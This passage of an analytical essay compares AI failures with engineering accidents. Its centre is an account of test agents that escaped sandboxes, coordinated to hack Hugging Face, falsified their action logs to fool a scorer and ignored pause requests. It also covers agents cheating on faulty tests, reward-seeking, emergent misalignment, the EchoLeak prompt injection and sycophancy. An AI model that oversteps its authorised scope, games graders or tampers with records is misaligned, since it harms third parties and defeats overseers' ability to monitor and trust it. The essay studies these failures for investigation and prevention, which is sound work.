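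Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Language models also made the final judgement about which submissions counted as cheating, although they did not know which condition each came from.

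The results also varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that a model's training strongly influences whether cheating spreads. Many of the effects also appeared when a single agent read a planted record, without a live group. The spread through a network may therefore be a fairly simple reaction to text, repeated from agent to agent. The group still matters in practice because it supplies the text. A developer who watched gpt-5.6-luna work alone would have seen it cheat only 7% of the time.

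### Organisations that avoid accidents

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations object to Perrow's pessimism. Such organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list the traits these organisations share, including putting safety first, careful design, backups, constant training (often in simulators) and a culture of watching for trouble.

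The dispute is about who should make decisions. Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time for discussion, while complex systems need decisions made by the people closest to the problem. He thinks an organisation can hardly do both. High-reliability researchers answer that it can, if it gives operators freedom to act but trains them all in the same goals and habits.

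According to Perrow, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and concluded that high-reliability theory was inadequate. Sagan found that the organisations often failed to learn from accidents and put other interests ahead of safety. He later argued that backups can do more harm than good. Perrow is not neutral, but he also reports evidence against his own side. Many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

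Williams and Yampolskiy favour a reconciliation by Shrivastava and colleagues, who think both sides neglect time. An organisation may be reliable for years while its everyday practice drifts from its written procedures. Then an emergency requires close coordination that its staff can no longer manage. Shrivastava and colleagues also argue that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait for an accident is longer than the system's life.

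That argument may reassure the owner of one plant with a 3% risk. It is less reassuring for a widely used AI model, because many copies run at once, so rare combinations of events occur sooner. Heavy use also produces more small failures that a company can learn from if it recognises them, though Maas doubts that it always can.

### Ignorance and excuses

Another objection is that "emergent" may simply mean that nobody has found the cause yet. Williams and Yampolskiy describe controllers, introduced in the 1970s and 1980s, that adjusted their own settings as they ran. Such a controller could work steadily for a long time, suddenly swing back and forth, and then settle down again. The behaviour looked mysterious but had a cause. During quiet periods, the controller's input varied too little for it to estimate its settings correctly, so they drifted until it became unstable. The swings then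 supplied the information it had lacked, which allowed it to settle.

In a similar case from Vaid's study, 33% of agents cheated in the first round of one team experiment, although the record was still empty. Vaid describes this cheating as emerging spontaneously. A further experiment traced it to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

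Defenders of the systems view can accept such explanations. Perrow claims that designers cannot foresee every combination of failures, which still allows investigators to explain an accident afterward, as they did when they described Three Mile Island almost second by second. The objection is still useful as a warning against stopping an investigation too early.

A company might also use the theory as an excuse, since nobody seems to be at fault for an accident that was bound to happen, but Perrow intended nearly the opposite. He complains that investigators tend to blame operators first, which spares managers the cost of redesigning the system. Maas makes the same complaint about AI and borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a human supervisor whose main function is to take the blame.

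Perrow holds the people who choose to build and run such systems responsible, and he wants them to simplify, scale back or abandon the most dangerous ones. He also blames many accidents on commercial pressure and on companies that leave the public to bear the consequences. To use his theory in its defence, a company would first have to show that it had not made an ordinary, preventable mistake, which Knight could not have done.

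## The view that AI failures are a category of their own

In Perrow's examples, a passive part fails, such as a valve that sticks or a seal that leaks, and the trouble spreads. Some people put AI failures in a category of their own because they think trained models can also fail in a way that no valve or order router can. They claim that a trained model's bad behaviour usually isn't caused by a faulty line of code, and that a capable agent can pursue the wrong aim competently, working around obstacles that would have stopped a malfunctioning program. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a facial recognition model that mistakes a picture on a bus for a jaywalker has no faulty line of code, but it isn't pursuing an aim either.

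### Is AI software?

The claim about faulty lines is often put as the slogan "AI is not software". Programs create a model and run it, but many things on a computer are not software. People blame the photographer for bad wedding photographs, not the program in the camera, and when a video meeting goes badly, the cause is usually the people in it. Defenders of the slogan think a model is more like the meeting than the program that carries it, because nobody chose the model's weights.

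Programmers have good objections to the claim that a model is not software. Running a model consists entirely of executing code. Software does not have to be predictable (a random number generator is software), easy to understand, or written by a person. The line between code and data is also blurred, since an engineer could write a model's weights into a program as constants and the result would still be a program. A photograph is a poor comparison because a computer runs a model on new input, which it does not do with a photograph.

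A better version of the claim is that AI failures need a different kind of explanation from conventional software failures. The human body works by chemistry, and doctors can sometimes repair it with chemistry, but chemistry is a bad way to explain why somebody changed jobs. Similarly, the multiplication of weights is ordinary code, but it seldom explains behavior such as Grok's praise of Hitler. This version does not depend on how software is defined. It implies that expectations formed on conventional software will mislead people about AI, and one can check each expectation separately.

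People expect bad behaviour to come from mistakes in the code. In a model it more often comes from the training data, which is far too large to inspect. FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, contains about 11.25 trillion words. For someone reading 250 words a minute without a break:

11.25 trillion ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes ≈ 85,600 years

Developers of conventional software expect a careful enough reader of the code to find the bug. Developers of AI models have no comparable way to trace a bad answer back to the training examples responsible for it, so they usually add more training data and see whether the behaviour goes away.

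When developers retrain a model to stop doing something, they learn only that it no longer does it on the prompts they tried, and an untried prompt may bring the behaviour back. A repaired bug in conventional software should stay repaired, but it can also return, as Anthropic's missing-word fault did when its engineers removed a workaround.

A program should also do the same thing every time it gets the same input. A language model can do this in principle, but companies usually add some randomness to its choice of words, and a change as small as a missing question mark can alter the answer. Conventional software can be inconsistent too. On the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, the same keystrokes were harmless or fatal depending on how fast the operator typed them.

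People who draw these contrasts admit that the contrasts do not hold for software that runs in parallel or across many machines, or for complicated interactions between software and human procedures. These exceptions include the Therac-25, Knight's eight servers and the flash crash, so the contrasts apply best to small, self-contained programs and not to the systems that have had famous accidents.

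The contrast about specifications is stronger. Engineers can write a program to meet a stated requirement, even if the requirement is wrong, as it was for Ariane 5. Developers can train a model to write English or pass a programming test, but nobody knows how to train one that is certain never to help with a crime, whatever the prompt. Developers also cannot list in advance what a model will be able to do. For example, members of the public discovered after release that some chatbots were good at working out where a photograph was taken.

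Engineers who build self-driving cars have a reply to this, which is that they never needed such certainty. They assume that every component sometimes fails, and add backups until the whole system is reliable enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has two steering systems and each fails on one trip in a thousand. If the failures are independent:

chance that both fail = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

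The same method could apply to a trained model with other models or ordinary code checking its output. But it would apply equally well to a factory with human workers, so it doesn't settle whether a model is like other software. The calculation is also valid only if the failures are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and failures are not independent at all if one component is trying to evade the others' checks.

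### Narrow training, broad effects

Two sets of experiments show how training can produce aims that nobody specified. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the original model gave no misaligned answers, while the retrained model gave them about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans.

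In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad misalignment did not appear. The insecure code was therefore not enough to cause it alone, and it also mattered whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving somebody.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad "yet uneven" because a model may answer one question badly and another well. They varied the training schedule to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could also partly predict which questions the model would answer badly by examining its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a question, before the narrow training began. The effect therefore has regular causes,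 but they are spread through the model, and a programmer who inspected the training code would find that it had worked correctly.

One could still call the insecure examples a fault, because a developer who trains a model on bad code has made a mistake. But it would be an odd fault, because someone who read the 6,000 examples would be unlikely to predict the result, as with Grok's three old instructions.

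The other experiment concerns reward hacking. A model trained on a grader's scores might learn to do what users want or whatever it expects the grader to score highly. Its behavior usually looks the same either way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, describes a way to tell which it has learned.

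Suppose researchers teach a model that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and the model begins to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user would like them. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers train the model on invented documents that state as fact that the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants the opposite, then see which the model follows. The test can then be an ordinary request that doesn't mention a grader, which matters because models often behave differently when they recognise a test.

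Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The training had rewarded pleasing the grader, though nobody had written that behavior into the model. Safety training might have weakened the tendency, so the result does not show how strong it is in released models.

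### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence that an agent can competently pursue the wrong aim comes from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each of which gives an agent a program with a known flaw to exploit in order to retrieve a secret string. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products, to see what the models could do.

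OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. By 13 July the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

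The agents got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service, found exposed Hugging Face login details, and then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they could read 956 stored secrets there.

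Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives Hugging Face's corrected figures of about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, with the agents inside its systems for about two and a half of those days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* says six days, which is closer to how long agents used the message board than to the length of the attack.

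The attack grew quickly. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another posted instructions for repeating it. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon joined in. By the afternoon, an agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Some agents assigned work to others, and one sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets gave up their own tasks to run risky experiments for the others, sometimes under pressure from them. The agents also made many mistakes, including announcing patterns on very little evidence, overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

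### What the agents were after

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken into Hugging Face to get answers to the test. This describes a familiar kind of cheating, like a student stealing the answer sheet.

Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues gave a different account. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to get the secret string for any task without solving it. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the string, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. The researchers think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

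The main evidence is the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a problem. The researchers had an AI model label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. They had little time to check the labels.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
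| A solution, or records of other attempts at the test | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records of other attempts. These motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want to read someone else's attempt to see how the scorer had treated it.

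OpenAI has revised its explanation but has not fully dropped the original one. In its August post, it still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. But it also says that most agents already had the correct string, in many cases days earlier, and carried on because they thought it would not be enough. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the string. They could have submitted it and passed, so attacking another company gained them nothing in score.

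### Knight and Hugging Face compared

At Knight, any order with the reused flag would have started Power Peg on the eighth server, every time. At OpenAI, the closest thing to a trigger was a task that the agent could not solve. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The rate per task is therefore far higher for the unsolved ones:

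(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. But an unsolvable task made misconduct more likely without guaranteeing it. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board, and a few of those that read about the attack refused to take part, including one that wrote that it was "clearly unethical".

The agents adapted repeatedly, whereas Knight's router did not adapt to anything. The router sent the same sort of order whatever happened to prices, and Power Peg spread to more servers only because Knight's staff changed them. An earlier set of agents had built a message board on the package service and overloaded it. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, and its repairs erased the board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board that worked differently. They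 also found new routes to the internet when the old ones closed.

The two cases differ most in whether the system had information about the limit it crossed. Knight's router contained no reference to the firm's $2 million limit, whereas the agents mentioned the limits of their task in their chains of thought. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its assignment.

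These statements sometimes affected what the agents did. One agent proposed using a hacked machine to e-mail a researcher and ask for access to a private dataset. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare, and the agent that vetoed the idea was probably also taking part in the attack. The researchers found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did so.

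In both cases outsiders noticed quickly and the firm had missed earlier warnings. The New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes. Hugging Face detected the intruders, cut them off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July over different activity, and the company made the connection to the break-in a day later.

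An engineer could study the human mistakes in both cases without knowing anything about AI. Knight's staff had ignored 97 e-mails. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents but decided the test could continue. After the overload in July, they fixed the weakness they knew about but did not recognise what the messages between agents meant. Knight had reacted just as narrowly to its smaller accident in October 2011.

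Knight's router did nothing to disguise its orders, but some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions to mislead the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small, successful tests of such falsification. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. There was little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human readers.

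### A badly designed test

A defender of the engineering view could accept all of this and still call the incident an ordinary mistake. OpenAI gave hacking tasks to thousands of agents with very large computing budgets, and many of those tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of the target programs, an agent cannot use the specified flaw to break in. No model had solved 22% of the tasks, a lower figure, perhaps because a model could sometimes get the string by another route. The agents shared a service that did not keep its users apart, and OpenAI's system for monitoring chains of thought was not running on the test.

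There is good evidence that correcting these mistakes would have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. As at Knight, an ordinary repair at any of several points would probably have prevented the accident or made it much smaller.

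The agents failed because their tasks were impossible, but that doesn't explain what they did next. A conventional program given an impossible task stops with an error or runs until somebody stops it. Models vary much more in how they respond. In Vaid's experiments, one model often cheated when given a faulty test, while another never did when given the same kind of test.

The tendency also predated the July test. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not reach, and it tried to break through the package service to get them. Another agent had to give a post on a practice social network a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there, and the training rewarded it. OpenAI found that such probing grew more common during a training run that contributed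 to the research model.

Those training tasks were broken because of ordinary engineering mistakes, so the engineering view reasonably explains how the problem began. But each time the training rewarded an agent for getting around a broken task, it adjusted the weights to make that behaviour more likely, and repairing the task afterwards does not undo the adjustment. If Knight had deleted Power Peg from its servers, Power Peg could not have run again. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked its weights away.

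Axios reports that two other companies, Anthropic and Meta, said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. All three companies might have designed their tests badly, but if the same mistake keeps leading to break-ins, the models are part of the explanation.

### Can a model have a motive?

Words such as "wanted" and "believed" are easy to object to when used about an AI agent. A language model learns from human writing, so an agent in difficulty will produce the kind of sentences a person in difficulty would write, whatever is happening inside it. One agent greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", but this isn't evidence that it was excited.

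A statement about motive can be a prediction about behaviour. If an agent is trying to get a high score from its grader, its behaviour should change when it receives different information about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested this prediction without needing to assume that the model had feelings or was conscious.

The two explanations of the July attack also lead to different predictions. Agents that only wanted the secret string should have stopped once they had it. Agents that wanted to pass, and assumed the scorer would check their methods, should have kept going, avoided looking at the string too early, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Many agents did these things, and some warned newcomers not to look at the string.

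This conduct is hard to explain without mentioning a false belief, or something that works like one. OpenAI's scorer did not check methods, so an engineer who studied it would find nothing that explained the tampering. Such a check existed only in the published version of the test and in the agents' reasoning about it. Power Peg's behaviour can be explained without mentioning beliefs, because the code and the flag are enough to predict every order it sent.

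The prediction fits individual agents less well. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned only that other agents' records might contain something new, and that it had a large budget and could help the others. Training had rewarded agents for probing whatever they could reach, and some may have been doing little more than that.

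## Whether causes can be found and repaired

The three views disagree about where AI failures come from, and one way to choose between them would be to count the causes of a large number of failures. Public databases already hold hundreds of AI incidents, and researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying them. Nobody has yet produced a reliable count, partly because the schemes use different criteria and partly because outsiders seldom learn the cause.

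### Schemes for sorting incidents

In 1994 Peter Neumann listed ten sources of computer-related risk, ranging from mistaken requirements to acts of God. One of them, "Evolution, maintenance, faulty upgrades, decommission", describes the Knight Capital accident fairly well. Scott and Yampolskiy found the list too broad because it includes hardware, and too narrow because it has little detail on software, so they instead extended a classification of AI risks that Yampolskiy had published in 2016.

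Scott and Yampolskiy's scheme records the consequences of a failure, how far people intended it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage of the product's life at which the problem entered. They classify the Therac-25 overdoses as negligent physical harm to individuals, preventable with some difficulty, with problems in design, development and operation. They classify the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist within hours of its release on Twitter, as accidental. They define a failure as accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and as negligent if somebody could have. Microsoft arguably should have foreseen what Twitter users would teach Tay, and Scott and Yampolskiy admit that such labels are partly subjective. They label the flash crash of 2010 both accidental and malicious.

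None of these descriptions gives a technical cause. An engineer who read the codes for Tay would learn roughly when the mistake was made, but not what to change.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes three types of failure in terms closer to their causes. In a failure of robustness, unusual input makes the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted, as in reward hacking. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

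They illustrate two of these with an imaginary power company whose software turns plants on and off according to expected profit. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data on a public feed. The data show a huge surplus of electricity, so the software shuts down several plants and causes a blackout. This is a failure of robustness. The company then adds a filter for obviously wrong data. A year later, during a heat wave, the software drives the turbines until they break because its goal does not account for wear and tear. This is a failure of specification. The blackout closely resembles Knight's smaller accident of October 2011, when a trading desk used test data to quote live prices, so failures of robustness are not unique to AI.

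Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to assign technical causes to real cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm involving AI. Their scheme records each system's goal, the methods it uses and the causes of its failure. The goal is usually clear from the news report. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, works out which methods such a system probably uses, and infers the likely causes from this information and expert knowledge. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential".

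Pittaras and McGregor had labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database. The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 causes, or 7.41 labels in total, and 48.68% of the labels were "known". But goals are nearly always known, so the figure for the other labels must be lower. If every goal was known:

known labels per incident = 0.4868 × 7.41 ≈ 3.61

known methods and causes per incident = 3.61 − 1.20 = 2.41 of 6.21, or about 39%

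The share for causes alone is probably even lower, because methods are easier to discover. The procedure can also reinforce earlier guesses, because an annotator who sees several face recognition failures labeled "distributional bias" is more likely to choose that label for the next one.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a scheme designed for AI agents that sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. It draws on aviation and other hazardous industries, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. System factors are developers' choices that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the system prompt and the surrounding code. Contextual factors are particular to the occasion and include an unclear request, a misleading web page or a tool with more access than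 the task needs. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. The agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for convenience and do not assume that an agent has a mind like a person's.

### EchoLeak under two schemes

In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's e-mail. An attacker could send an e-mail containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would follow them and give away confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw. Ezell and colleagues found that it involved all three kinds of factor they describe. It also fits all three categories that Arnold and Toner described in 2021.

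| Scheme | Category | How EchoLeak fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | System | The surrounding code did not filter out the hidden instructions or block the leak |
| Ezell and colleagues | Contextual | The attacker's e-mail was in an inbox that Copilot could read |
| Ezell and colleagues | Cognitive | Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway |
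| Arnold and Toner | Robustness | Hostile input caused a malfunction |
| Arnold and Toner | Specification | Copilot followed instructions in general, though its designers wanted it to follow only the user's |
| Arnold and Toner | Assurance | No control caught the leak as it happened |

These descriptions are compatible, and several suggest different repairs. Microsoft could improve the filter, a customer could limit which e-mails Copilot reads, and the model's developer could train it to give some sources of instructions priority over others. Having several descriptions is useful for preventing another EchoLeak, but it is a serious problem for anyone measuring what share of AI failures come from the model, because the result depends on which description the annotator prefers.

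The public record also doesn't show which cognitive error occurred. Ezell and colleagues write that to find out, investigators would need the e-mail itself, the model's reasoning, its output and a history of changes to Copilot's defences.

### Why nobody can count the causes

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, none of which has been applied to the whole database. They accept this variety because schemes for causes and schemes for harms serve different purposes. They see a bigger problem in the differing definitions of an incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs its own incident monitor, requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses.

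It is also unsettled whether a recurring failure counts once or every time. The Therac-25 cases could enter a database as one dangerous product, six overdoses or several separate faults, and the share of incidents due to coding errors would change with each choice. Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind current language models.

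Even if everyone agreed on all this, databases would still lack the evidence they need. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect incidents from news articles, which rarely contain an agent's logs or details of its design. Ezell and colleagues describe a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The AI Incident Database attributed the remarks to "distributional bias", but better records might have revealed a more specific cause, such as badly written instructions for the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

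Records like those in the OECD's monitor can fall far short of an investigation. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), combines incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic under one heading. An AI wrote the summary, and the explanation of the entry's label starts from what the news article "centers on". The entry classifies the coverage and cannot show why the agents escaped, though this may be a sensible way to keep track of many articles.

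News coverage is also a biased sample. Companies themselves miss many failures of their own systems until somebody complains. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Journalists then choose the cases that interest readers, such as a chatbot that praises Hitler rather than a compiler fault that drops a word. Company postmortems overrepresent conventional bugs, so neither kind of record could confirm or refute Vardhan's claim that most failures begin outside the model.

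### Forty-four incidents and a plan for investigating them

We might therefore learn more from a few thorough investigations than from a large count of incidents. METR, which evaluates AI models, gathered 44 incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the incidents came from public documents, private reports by companies and cheating in METR's own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists sandbox escapes, invented results, attempts to cover tracks and agents that gained extra permissions.

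METR charted the incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and how much it did to conceal this. It concluded that agents with hard tasks routinely overstepped or deceived to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The chart does not explain why the agents acted as they did. The 44 incidents also can't be converted into a rate, because they come from such different sources that there is no common total to divide by.

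On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such cases. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would lead the investigation or at least review it in depth. They would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then look for what in training caused the behaviour and assess whether the company's planned repair would address it.

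To find the cause of an AI failure, investigators would need complete transcripts, which let them follow an agent's stated reasons step by step. These reasons are useful but not conclusive. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its actions. Investigators can test a suspected cause better by rerunning the same model in a similar situation and changing one condition at a time, for example by replacing an impossible task with a possible one.

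METR also wants investigators to have a model search the training data to find out how often similar episodes occurred during training. The most demanding step is an ablation like xAI's experiments on Grok's instructions, except that developers leave out part of the training data. This takes longer than deleting a line of instructions because developers have to train a model again. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

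*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about "model forensics", gives another reason to look for the cause of a failure. A harmful action is not enough to prove misalignment, because the model may have acted for a benign reason. For instance, an agent that deletes a database may have misread the request. According to the post, researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

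### What the Hugging Face inquiry could not examine

OpenAI let outside investigators in soon after the attack, but on much narrower terms than METR had proposed. Wijk and colleagues agreed with the company to investigate seven questions, on topics such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and their attempts at concealment. The agreed scope excluded three subjects from METR's proposal: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how it could be corrected.

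This last exclusion kept Wijk and colleagues from pursuing at least one promising lead. A researcher mentioned that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. An engineer would want to change that specific condition and test the effect. OpenAI also redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

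The investigators could not rerun that model either, because OpenAI had restricted access to it and said that even its own researchers could no longer use it. The precaution was reasonable, but it also prevented the experiments most likely to explain the behaviour.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of words long, so they left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided the computing credit for the analysis, about $400,000, for free. The AI readers made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description. The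 AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to check the account, suggested that it might have made the episode sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

They also disclose that OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. To its credit, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied much more data when they pointed out gaps.

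Knight faced a regulator that could bring a case against it. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no US government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. The limits of the inquiry are therefore only weak evidence that the cause can't be found. Outsiders did not look for it in the training, but OpenAI did and found broken tasks that had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions.

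### Repairing code and repairing a model

Once a programmer finds a fault in code, the repair is usually specific. CrowdStrike stopped its crashes by supplying the missing 21st value, and it had to know the cause to do so.

When a trained model fails, its developers can return to an earlier version, train the model further, change its instructions or restrict what it can do, often without knowing the cause. This is convenient in an emergency, but a successful repair may teach them very little about what went wrong.

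Sometimes the cause is obvious and the repair is a single sentence. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt about events after its training data ended. The model was not to call such events unverified or rumoured, but to tell the user when its training data ended. Ezell and colleagues suggest that users had found the earlier answers confusing. Everyone understood why the model lacked this information, so nobody needed to study its weights to find the cause.

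### The sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI had a harder case in April 2025. On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

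The rollback worked well as a repair. Users had a more balanced model again about five days after the release began, and OpenAI did not need to know which of its changes was responsible. Restoring an old version can be dangerous, as it was at Knight, where the new flag had a different meaning in the old program. But the old GPT-4o could answer the same messages as the new one, and OpenAI took a day to make the change so that it would not cause new problems.

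OpenAI published its first explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). The company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with OpenAI's longer account of 2 May and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

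According to the longer account, the score that an answer receives in training combines several weighted reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified version with made-up scores shows how this could happen. Let w be the weight on user ratings:

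combined score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Combined score, w = 0.2 | Combined score, w = 0.5 |
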